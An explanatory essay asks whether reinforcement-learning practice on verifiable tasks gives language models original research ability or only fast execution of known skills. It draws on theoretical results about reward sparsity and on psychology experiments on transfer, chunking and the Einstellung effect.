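# Does Vast Practice Give AI Systems Research Ability, or Only Fast, Flawless Execution of Known Skills?

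## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. Broadly, companies train the model on an enormous body of human writing and then have it practise, which here means attempting tasks repeatedly with feedback. The tasks include mathematics problems, programming jobs, office chores and many others whose results a computer can check. Practice clearly makes models better at the kinds of task they practise, but people disagree about what else it does. Some think it only makes known skills fast and reliable. Others think sufficiently varied practice also produces the ability to do original research, including the ability to open new fields. Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research depend partly on which view is right.

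### From reading to practice

Training starts with text prediction. Developers give a neural network a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more probable. The chipmaker NVIDIA published its whole procedure in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and it used 20 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, academic writing and other text for this stage. The result is a base model, which is a language model that has had no reinforcement learning. NVIDIA then had its model imitate worked examples, many of them written by other AI models, before practice began.

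The usual form of practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The method goes back to a 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after the text stage. "Verifiable" means an automatic check supplies the score. In the notation of *ReSyn* (2026), each question $Q$ comes with a verifier $V$. The model writes several separate attempts $a_1, \ldots, a_G$, and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

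Most developers score an attempt against the model's other attempts at the same task. NVIDIA used 16 attempts per task. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. These differences, usually rescaled, determine how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages each attempt. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

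That arithmetic limits which tasks developers can use for practice. Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a model should succeed at a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones. So RLVR works on things the model can already do occasionally. Training on easier tasks can bring some tasks with a 0% success rate within reach, and a large part of the dispute is about how far this can extend what the model can do.

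An environment is a family of training tasks together with their rules and the check that scores them. One might be a codebase containing a bug, where the check runs tests on the model's repair. Another might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must build a table of revenue by region. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check, and the use of office tasks has been growing fast. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000.

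Published counts of environments are hard to compare because a coding environment often contains one task, while an office environment may contain hundreds. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a mid-sized model across 147 environments. NVIDIA ran one RLVR stage over all its environments at once, from software engineering and web search to chat and safety. It found that with so many kinds of task, each got only a small share of the training signal, so it also trained more than ten specialist models and had the main model learn from their token-by-token feedback on its own attempts.

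### Two students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the sceptical case with a story about two students. He told it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One student sets out to become the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique, until the algorithms come quickly and without error. The other finds the contests interesting, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed.

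Sutskever went on to say that models resemble the 10,000-hour student, "but even more". Developers collect every existing contest problem, generate variations, and train on them all. It would not be surprising if the resulting skill did not extend beyond such problems. Sutskever was trying to explain why models do well on hard tests and then fail at simple things, which he found odd. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when told about the second, it may bring back the first. He suspected that companies choose their training environments with the tests in mind, and he thought that models generalise far worse than people do.

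The analogy is flawed because the two students differ in more than hours of practice. Anyone who excels after 100 hours probably had more talent to begin with (Sutskever himself credits that student with having "it"), so a better career would not show that the other student's extra 9,900 hours did no good, let alone that they did harm. A fair comparison would give the same student both amounts of practice. The 10,000-hour student also practises only one thing, whereas developers now spread a model's practice over many. Patel raised this in the conversation, noting that one could either keep adding environments or look for a method for learning more from each.

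Both men were arguing about transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that nobody practised. Psychologists distinguish two kinds in people. *Cognitive Training*, a review of attempts to raise general mental ability, defines near transfer as carrying a skill between closely related domains, as when studying algebra helps with geometry. Far transfer is between loosely related domains, and an example would be algebra helping with Chinese. The difference is one of degree, and there is no agreed way to measure it. To test for transfer in a model, researchers keep some tasks out of training and score the model on these held-out tasks before and after practice.

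Practice on one kind of task does transfer to some others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that practised on about 120,000 coding environments and also improved at mathematics and general reasoning. But these improvements were measured on tests with known answers, which are still far removed from research.

### Three levels of research

Research covers several kinds of work. Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* separates proving a stated claim from asking the right questions and from opening new fields, and the same division applies to other subjects. The history of one algebra problem illustrates all three. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told that history to Patel in *AI and the future of math*, a 2026 interview.

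A posed problem is a question that someone has already stated, with a known standard for a correct answer. Schoolchildren learn a formula for solving quadratic equations, which have degree two because the highest power of the unknown is two. Italian mathematicians found formulas for degrees three and four in the sixteenth century. Whether one existed for degree five remained an open question until the 1820s, when Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of that kind can exist. Abel did not have to invent the question, and other mathematicians could check his proof against it.

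Question finding means choosing or inventing a question worth answering. Some fifty years before Abel, Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked why the known formulas work at all. Shuffling the four letters of $ab + cd$ in all 24 possible ways gives only three different expressions: $ab + cd$, $ac + bd$ and $ad + bc$. Lagrange saw that this makes it possible to turn an equation of degree four into one of degree three, which people could already solve. To do the same for degree five, he needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values under all 120 shuffles, and there seemed to be none. Lagrange solved no new equation this way, but his work, which Abel read, moved the inquiry from formulas to symmetry and raised the suspicion that mathematicians should look for a proof of impossibility.

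Field opening means introducing concepts that let people ask kinds of questions they could not state before. Évariste Galois, who had also read Lagrange, proposed as a teenager to study the symmetries themselves instead of the formulas. His work led to group theory, the study of operations, such as shuffles, that one can combine and undo. The open problem Galois solved is hard to name, since Abel had already dealt with the famous one. Reviewers rejected Galois's papers. Joseph Liouville took up his notes in the 1840s, well after Galois had died in a duel, and Camille Jordan wrote something like a modern treatment only around 1870. In the twentieth century, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used groups to predict quarks.

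The levels overlap. A person working on a hard posed problem has to find smaller questions along the way, and Lagrange's question began as one of these. Research taste, the skill of judging which questions, ideas or experiments will prove fruitful, helps at every level. The difference between Abel's work and Galois's is how soon anyone could tell that it had succeeded. A proof takes weeks or months to check, while the worth of group theory took most of a century to establish. This delay matters for RLVR, which needs a score at the end of each attempt.

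### Three hypotheses about practice

The execution hypothesis, the strict form of Sutskever's story, is that practice only makes a model do quickly and reliably what the base model could already do some of the time. This effect is also called sharpening, and researchers look for it with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A base model with a 5% success rate on a task would solve it about 96% of the time if it had 64 attempts. If practice lifts the success rate on a single attempt from 5% to 70%, pass@64 rises only from 96% to nearly 100%. The execution hypothesis predicts this pattern across whole sets of tasks, with large gains at one attempt and hardly any at many. It also predicts that gains shrink as held-out tasks become less like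 the practised ones, and that new discoveries come only where the solution was routine and nobody had worked it out.

The recombination hypothesis holds that practice does yield new results, which the model reaches by combining known methods at great speed. If so, AI should solve posed problems, including famous ones, and experts should recognise the known methods in its solutions. Counterexamples and methods borrowed from a neighbouring field should be common, while skill at choosing questions should lag well behind. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, likewise sorts AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Sanderson compares such work to a lightning bolt between two fields.

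According to the variety hypothesis, practice on enough different kinds of task yields question finding and, eventually, field opening. Sanderson describes field opening as building a mountain. His example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which connects the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask the question that connects them. If the hypothesis is right, transfer should reach further as developers add new kinds of environment, and models with more varied practice should propose questions that specialists choose to work on, even when the specialists don't know where the questions came from. Later, the models should produce concepts that other researchers adopt. The case of Galois shows how long adoption can take, so the fact that AI has not yet opened a field is weak evidence against the hypothesis. It would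 be much stronger evidence if transfer failed to widen as environments multiplied.

The line between recombination and opening a new field is not sharp. Patel suggested to Sanderson that general relativity might count as connecting two existing ideas, special relativity and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. If many great advances are like that, a machine that only recombines existing ideas could make major advances.

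All three hypotheses concern practice, but a finished model's abilities also have other sources. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on their own) running at once in the group that produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Such a success could come from what the model read, what it practised, or the amount of searching. To separate these, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after practice, with an equal number of attempts.

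### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If practice gives execution only, AI can write the code and run the experiments of an AI laboratory, but people must still supply the ideas, and progress is limited by how fast they do. If it gives recombination, the forecast depends on how much of AI research consists of posed problems. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that most of it does, since laboratories want more efficient training and smarter models and can measure both without new theory. This is part of why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a measure before anyone can improve it, and that defining it is most of the work, which would make AI research largely question finding. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures already exist,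 such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. If the variety hypothesis holds, Wu's objection is much weaker, because the models would learn to define the measures as well.

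## Theoretical arguments about what reward can teach

How far practice can take a model beyond its base model is partly a mathematical question. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model has already done, so the result depends heavily on how often the model does the right thing before training and on what the check can detect.

### Why a model has to succeed first

The simplest training rule is the policy gradient. A model with weights $w$ receives a question $x$ and writes an answer $y$, which had probability $p_w(y \mid x)$ under those weights. Once the check has returned the reward $r$, again 1 or 0, the training program updates the weights:

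$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, r\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)$, is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the probability of the answer the model just wrote, and $\eta$ sets how far to move. After a correct answer, the weights move a little in that direction. After a wrong one, $r$ is zero and they don't move. Scoring attempts against their group's average also makes wrong answers less probable, but learning still requires at least one correct answer.

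If each of a model's attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the pass@k formula gives a chance of $1-(1-p)^n$ of at least one success in $n$ attempts. The first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is 20 attempts at a 5% success rate and a million at a rate of one in a million. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, identifies exploration as the main difficulty of RLVR, because automatic scores contain little noise but positive ones may be rare.

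Even when a model succeeds, it learns little from the success, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated that early reasoning models gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, since a single attempt could run to more than 10,000 tokens.

### A task with twenty steps

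Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model does each one correctly half the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about once in a million tries. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing any reward is roughly one in a thousand. An even chance would take about 700,000 attempts, which makes practising the task directly impractical.

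Now suppose the model practises shorter tasks that use the same steps, and its success rate on each step rises to 95%. It then completes the full 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 36%, without ever having practised it. The full task has also become a good training task, because its success rate is now well inside the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees look for. At 80% per step, the model would complete the full task about 1% of the time, and at 90% about 12%, so anyone who tested only the full task would see almost no success for a long time and then what looks like a new ability.

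Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this obstacle the multiplicative barrier in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, and their models overcame it on some multi-step problems after practising only single steps.

Making known steps more reliable can therefore allow a model to solve problems that were previously out of reach. This is a problem for the execution hypothesis, which predicts large gains when the model gets one attempt and hardly any when it gets many. In the example, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts rises from 0.1% to practically 100% only because old steps became reliable. But the model must have some chance of completing every step to begin with. If a problem needs a concept that the model never produces, the chance of solving it stays at zero, even if the model perfects the other 19 steps.

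The calculation above also wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. The chance of a flawless run is the product of each step's success rate *given that all the earlier steps went right*. The calculation uses average rates instead, which can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the model gets 90% of steps right on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Its average is still 50% per step, but it completes about 6% of the tasks, not one in a million.

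In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail more on longer tasks because they face a constant risk of failure per unit of work, as they would if tasks consisted of equal, independent subtasks. He has since given up this explanation because the risk appears to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the data cannot show whether the risk falls within each task or is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. In the second case, the risk would appear to fall because the attempts still going after a long time would mostly be at easier tasks.

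One mistake can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models carry out long runs of trivial steps, looking up numbers and adding them. Models made more errors when their own record already contained some, and hiding the older part of the record helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect goes away when models reason before they answer. This effect matters only where the model could still repair the damage, because where one mistake is fatal, the attempt has already failed. Repair can greatly improve the chance of success. If the model in the example still got half its steps wrong but later fixed four out of five of these mistakes, each step would end up right 90% of the time and the whole would succeed about 12% of the time.

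The example also assumes that a step the model learned in short tasks still succeeds 95% of the time inside a long one. Only experiments can test whether the skill transfers this way.

### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves theorems about the need for occasional success. In its setting, an answer consists of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options. Every question has exactly one correct answer, and the check returns 1 only if all $N$ tokens match it. In the paper's simplified model, a frozen network turns the text into numerical features, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. The paper assumes that some setting of this layer would score the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least $\gamma$, provided the answer is correct so far. A perfect solution therefore exists, and the paper studies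 how many checks it takes to find it.

If the base model gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, a policy-gradient method can bring the error on such questions down to $\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

checks, leaving out logarithmic factors. This is manageable when $\alpha$ is 5%. But a base model that can only guess has $\alpha = k^{-N}$, and then the number of checks grows like $k^N$. With two options per token and 20 tokens, $k^N$ is the same million as in the example above. With 40 tokens it is a trillion.

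Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile for a whole set of questions. They rank the questions by the base model's chance of answering them correctly, from lowest to highest. The likelihood quantile at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ is the chance at the point 5% of the way up the ranking. To get the overall error below 5%, a developer needs a number of checks that grows as one divided by this chance. This requirement, the base model barrier, means on the order of a billion checks or more if the chance is one in a billion. The two also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that relies on final-answer checks does much better, and that no cleverer pretraining on the same examples removes the barrier.

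Step-level rewards can avoid the exponential search that final-answer rewards require. If the check can confirm after each token that the answer is correct so far, the model can try tokens until one passes, keep it, and move on. For an answer of $N$ tokens with $k$ choices for each, the number of checks then grows like $N \times k$ instead of $k^N$. For 20 two-way choices, that is 40 checks instead of a million. In a simulation with 128-token answers, 4 of the 32 groups of questions started with a chance of success below one in a trillion. Final-answer rewards left the success rate in these groups at zero, while step-level rewards raised their average.

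Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared a real model, Qwen3-8B, with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. The trained model was generally better, but both scored zero on the hardest problems. This result is consistent with the barrier but is only weak evidence for it. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually score zero in 64, so training may have raised the success rate on some of these problems without changing the score.

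How far these results apply to research depends on their assumptions. The exponential count describes the worst case, in which progress on some questions need not help with others. Proofs and programs usually have many correct versions, which makes a correct one easier to find. In a large model, training changes the features as well. The favorable result for step-level rewards assumes that the rewards are accurate, which is hard to achieve in research, where scoring a step would mean judging whether a half-finished idea was on the right track. Varied environments may supply some of these rewards indirectly. If one step of a long task appears elsewhere as a separate short task, the short task's check scores that step, which is how the model in the 20-step example overcame the difficulty.

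### The task-advantage ratio

Occasional success is not always enough, because a check on the final answer can also reward the wrong steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when a model learns the right ones. Their model already has a fixed set of skills, each of which turns the text so far into one next token. At each of $S$ steps the model picks a skill, and training changes only how likely it is to pick each one. For a given skill at a given step, the task-advantage ratio is

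$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model picks this skill here})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model picks another skill here})}$$

A proof shows that the average update towards a skill equals $1 - 1/\rho$ times factors that are never negative, where $\rho$ is the success rate of attempts that use the skill divided by the success rate of attempts that don't. If attempts with the skill succeed 6% of the time and attempts without it 2%, then $\rho$ is 3 and training reinforces the skill. If $\rho$ is below 1, training suppresses the skill, even when it is part of the correct solution.

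The main theorem assumes that, throughout training, the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. Here $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number, different from the $\alpha$ in the last section. Under these assumptions, the model learns the correct sequence in a number of training rounds that grows roughly as $S^2$. Tasks in which mistakes lower the chance of success without eliminating it meet these assumptions. If a wrong step still leaves an 80% chance of recovery, $\alpha$ is at least 0.25 however long the task is.

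Parity puzzles come close to violating it. One such puzzle has a row of 20 switches, some of which belong to a secret subset. The correct answer is whether an even or an odd number of switches in the subset are on, and the model goes along the row deciding which switches to count. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time by luck, so a model that makes 19 of the 20 decisions correctly earns no more reward than one that makes 10 correctly. For a base model that picks at random, $\alpha$ is only about one in 500,000.

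Barzilai and colleagues also give a small example in which a weak base model learns the wrong thing. The question is the number 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the model writes two more numbers. The check accepts "1, 1" after either question, and also accepts "2, 2" if the question was 1. Always writing 1 is therefore correct every time, while always writing 2 is correct half the time. Suppose the model writes each number independently, choosing 1 with probability $p$. If its first number is 1, it succeeds with probability $p$. If its first number is 2, it succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio of the first probability to the second is $2p/(1-p)$, which is above 1 only if $p$ is above one third. A base model that starts at $p = 0.3$ already succeeds about a third of the time, so it is rewarded often, but training leads it to write 2 every time and stay at 50%.

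The $S^2$ result understates how much sampling is needed. Barzilai and colleagues train only on successes and keep sampling until they have some, but their count of rounds leaves out the failed attempts. In the 20-step task where one mistake is fatal, the ratio for the correct step is the best possible, because no attempt succeeds without it, but the first success still takes a million tries. The theorem also does not establish whether RLVR creates new skills, because it assumes that the skills are fixed. They based that assumption on experiments suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the base model already has, which is itself part of the dispute.

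### Ord's argument about questions

Both sets of theorems assume that the question and a way to check the answer are given. In his August 2026 essay on mathematics, Ord asks where good questions come from, and he doubts that current training teaches models to find them.

Ord begins by measuring how much information a question and its answer each contribute. A yes/no question and its answer together make a proposition, such as a theorem, and the answer supplies only one bit. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question already contained 199 of them. When the question asks for an object instead, the answer supplies the bits needed to specify it, and the question contains the rest. Ord concludes that finding the right question can be half of the work or more.

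Bits probably do not measure work, however. They measure the length of a statement, and a pointless question can be as long as a deep one. Mathematicians needed more than 250 years to settle whether a general formula exists for equations of degree five, although the answer is a single bit. The count does show that anyone who sets out to prove a stated conjecture has already been given nearly all of the statement, so success at proving it is little evidence of the ability to come up with it.

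Ord then argues that sifting through possible statements cannot find good questions. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about $10^{102}$ ways to fill a line of 60 characters, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. He imagines a machine that goes through all statements in turn and can prove any true one in a microsecond. The stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Recognizing important questions on sight would not help, because there are too many questions to look at. One has to produce important questions while producing at most a tiny fraction of the unimportant ones, which is possible because mathematicians do it.

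This rules out exhaustive search, but language models don't search that way. There are even more possible proofs than possible questions, and models find proofs because training has concentrated probability on sensible text. The same could hold for questions. If one in a thousand of a model's questions were worth answering, a set of 5,000 would have a more than 99% chance of containing a good one, and someone would only have to pick it out. The argument therefore depends on whether anything can pick out the good questions, which Ord's remaining point addresses. He writes that there is no good benchmark for asking the right questions, and therefore no good training data or verifiable reward. Patel made much the same point in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Sanderson, where he said that a benchmark and a training environment are fundamentally the same thing.

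Ord considers new fields even more important. He argues that nothing fundamental kept the ancients from inventing probability theory, and that someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures in the sand. Yet it took another two thousand years for anyone to have those ideas. If he is right about this history, the delay was not due to a lack of background knowledge or skill at proof. He allows that AI may do such work very soon, but he sees very little evidence either way.

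### Could a reward for questions exist?

One reply is to wait and reward questions for what comes of them, but for group theory that would have meant waiting most of a century. The value can also turn up in unexpected places. *Math after AI* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, recalls that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought number theory and relativity had no use in war and would probably have none for many years. Number theory is now the basis of public-key cryptography, and GPS depends on relativity. The essay warns against assuming that AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories, but holds that nobody could verify the value of AI's basic science in the near future.

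The outcomes of old papers are already known, however, so a developer can train a judge on them and use its predictions as the reward. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model learned to predict which of two papers would gather more citations, and a second practised proposing ideas that the first preferred. The judge compares the ideas in a group with one another, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, because some idea nearly always beats another. A reward is therefore available, but it is unclear whether it is good enough.

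*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) objects that citations, awards and acceptances reflect the whole paper, including its execution, writing, timing and authors, and that a judge trained on them inherits their biases. Experts who rate the ideas alone often disagree. In a study the paper cites, they agreed on only 56% of rankings of ideas, compared with 66% and 72% for reviewers of complete papers at two conferences. The training task may also leave out the choice of question. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) likewise trained a model on predicted citations but gave it the research goal each time, so it practised finding approaches to questions other people had chosen.

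Predicted influence seems weakest as a reward for teaching AI systems to open new fields. A judge trained on past citations learns what research communities have tended to welcome, and communities can reject work that opens a field, as Galois's reviewers did with his papers. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored AI-generated ideas by whether similar papers appeared in the following 30 months and how well those papers did. Ideas that language models rated as more novel tended to score lower. Jiang infers that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, which seems plausible. But the method would also give a low score to a profound idea that nobody else had within 30 months.

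Other rewards can be computed from the subject matter itself, without waiting. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program, the Automated Mathematician, chose what to explore next by rating concepts on features such as how many examples they had and how they were linked to concepts it already rated as interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses a language model to write the measure of interest, which led to more discoveries of concepts in elementary number theory than hand-written measures did. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that even a learned measure may rest on a single criterion, the production of further concepts. *Ask-E* (2026) rewards a model for writing questions that stronger models can answer and weaker ones cannot. This reward is quick and automatic, but it measures difficulty, and a difficult question may not matter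 to anyone.

### Could the skill come free?

Ord also allows that models may have picked up the skill during pretraining or while learning to prove things. Pretraining text contains many questions that people thought worth asking, along with what came of them, so a model that predicts this text well has presumably learned something about which questions people ask. Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, without their training, picked the more cited of two papers 82% of the time, about as often as their best trained judge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the papers dated from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4 may have read about their success, and it had also been through reinforcement learning. Picking the better of two finished papers is also easier than coming up with the idea for either.

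Practice at writing proofs could plausibly teach part of the skill of finding questions, because a model has to pose smaller problems to solve a hard one. If asking a certain kind of sub-question makes the final proof more likely to succeed, asking it has a task-advantage ratio above 1 and training reinforces it. But this verifiable reward only covers questions that help within the same attempt. Lagrange's question about symmetry did not lead to a solution in his own attempt, so a check on the final answer would have given him zero reward.

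For questions like his, making more attempts is not enough. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ implies that a model will produce even a very rare kind of idea if it makes enough attempts, but reinforcement learning can make such ideas more common only if something recognises them when they appear.

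## Experiments on people: how far a practised skill carries

Unlike Sutskever's story of the two students, experiments can separate practice from talent, by testing the same people before and after they practise or by choosing at random who practises what. Psychologists have run both kinds of experiment for more than a century. Practice usually helped with new tasks that shared specific parts with the practised one, and people often failed to use what they knew until someone prompted them.

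### Estimating areas and marking letters

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth had six people estimate the areas of paper shapes. The six then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess, and took the first test again. By the end of practice, their average errors on the practice rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, their average errors were between 5 and 21 square centimetres, and two people did worse than before practising. Even on rectangles of the practised shape, most people made larger errors without being told the true area after each guess.

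One person's average error on the other shapes fell from 28 to about 5, by far the largest improvement. This person had formed the habit of correcting for a constant error, which helps with any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a habit or a remembered standard of size.

Thorndike and Woodworth found much the same with reading. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Their improvement carried over only partly to other pairs of letters, and accuracy rose most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair. Some of the apparent transfer was only familiarity with the test, since eight people who did no practice in between also took 5 to 14% less time on their second try. In another trial, one person practised marking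 English verbs for about 250 minutes. Errors on verbs fell from 22 to 11, but errors on other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments rough and warned against relying on any individual's record.

The theory of identical elements is hard to refute because it doesn't specify in advance what counts as an element. If correcting one's own bias counts, then so might asking why a method works, which would be useful in nearly all research. The theory is more informative when the shared parts are known, as in the earlier 20-step example, where the short tasks and the long one used the same steps.

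### Eighty digits and seven letters

Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, followed one person through far more practice. They paid an undergraduate, SF, whose memory and intelligence were average for a college student, to repeat lists of random digits. An experimenter read one digit per second. The next list was one digit longer if SF repeated the list correctly and one digit shorter if he didn't. Over about two years and more than 250 hours of practice, the number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to about 80.

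For four days SF only rehearsed the sounds, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to treat groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. Later he added other codes for groups that could not be times, so that 896 became a very old man of 89.6 years. He also developed a system for retrieving the groups in order. But he could still repeat only about seven random consonants.

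SF's progress doesn't fit the execution hypothesis well. At the start he had essentially no chance of repeating 80 digits, and he learned to do it by finding a new method rather than by rehearsing faster. But the method depended on what he already knew about running, and it didn't help him remember letters. A single case also can't show how often practice leads to such a discovery. Another participant, whom Chase and Ericsson describe as unmotivated, quit after a couple of weeks without finding a system and hardly improved.

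### Chunking and automatic skill

SF remembered three or four digits as a single item, which psychologists call a chunk. The best-known evidence for chunking comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed three players positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game positions, with about 25 pieces on the board, a master placed about 16 correctly, a good club player 8 and a beginner 4. When the researchers rearranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Later experiments found that strong players usually keep some advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one.

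Chase and Simon's explanation is that everyone can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory, but a master's chunks each contain four or five pieces in a familiar arrangement. Familiar patterns also seem to help masters choose moves. Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but no more of them. This resembles research taste within a single field, since masters have learned which possibilities deserve attention. However, chess is a favourable case because players soon find out who won and the rules never change.

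Practice also makes people faster. According to the power law of practice, the time a task takes after $N$ repetitions is roughly

$$T_N = T_1 N^{-b}$$

where $T_1$ is the time for the first attempt and $b$ depends on the task. If $b$ is 0.25, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 16%, and halving the time takes 16 times as much practice. The law describes averages well, though part of its shape may come from averaging over people who improve at different rates.

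In one theory of how skills become automatic, proposed by the psychologist Gordon Logan, a person first works out each answer with a general method, and every solved case leaves a memory. As these memories accumulate, the person more and more often remembers an answer before the general method produces one. This saves time and effort, but the person may then stop before finding anything better.

### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

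Abraham Luchins demonstrated this danger in 1942 with problems about imaginary water jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is to measure out 100. One can fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Luchins gave people five problems with this kind of solution, followed by two that also had a shorter one. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, for example, the old method works, but so does $23 - 3$.

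*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants missed the shorter method. When Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the five introductory problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The participants could still find the shorter method, however. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half did so when Luchins told them not to be blind.

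In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 students to practise the long method on between 0 and 40 problems before the test.

| Practice problems | Seconds on the last practice problem | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem that required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% | 95% |
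| 1 | 32 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 41 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 26 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 22 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 18 | 7% | 43% |

The groups were small, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but the students generally became faster and more rigid with more practice. Some theories predict that flexibility returns once a skill is automatic, because this frees attention. Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of flexibility returning, although 40 problems may be too few for this to happen.

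Bilalić and colleagues tested people with far more practice. They gave chess players a position with a famous five-move route to checkmate and a less familiar three-move route, and asked for the shortest win. Everyone saw the famous route first. All six grandmasters then found the shorter one, as did half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters (the lowest of these four ranks, but still far above the average player). When the researchers moved one piece so that the famous route no longer worked, every player who had missed the shorter route found it. The familiar solution had lowered these experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have almost no chance against them.

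The players who missed the shorter win thought they had looked for it. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports the eye movements of another group of candidate masters. Even while these players believed they were looking for another route, their eyes stayed mostly on squares that mattered to the famous one. A similar problem could affect AI models, since making many attempts helps a model less if practice has made nearly all of them start in the same way.

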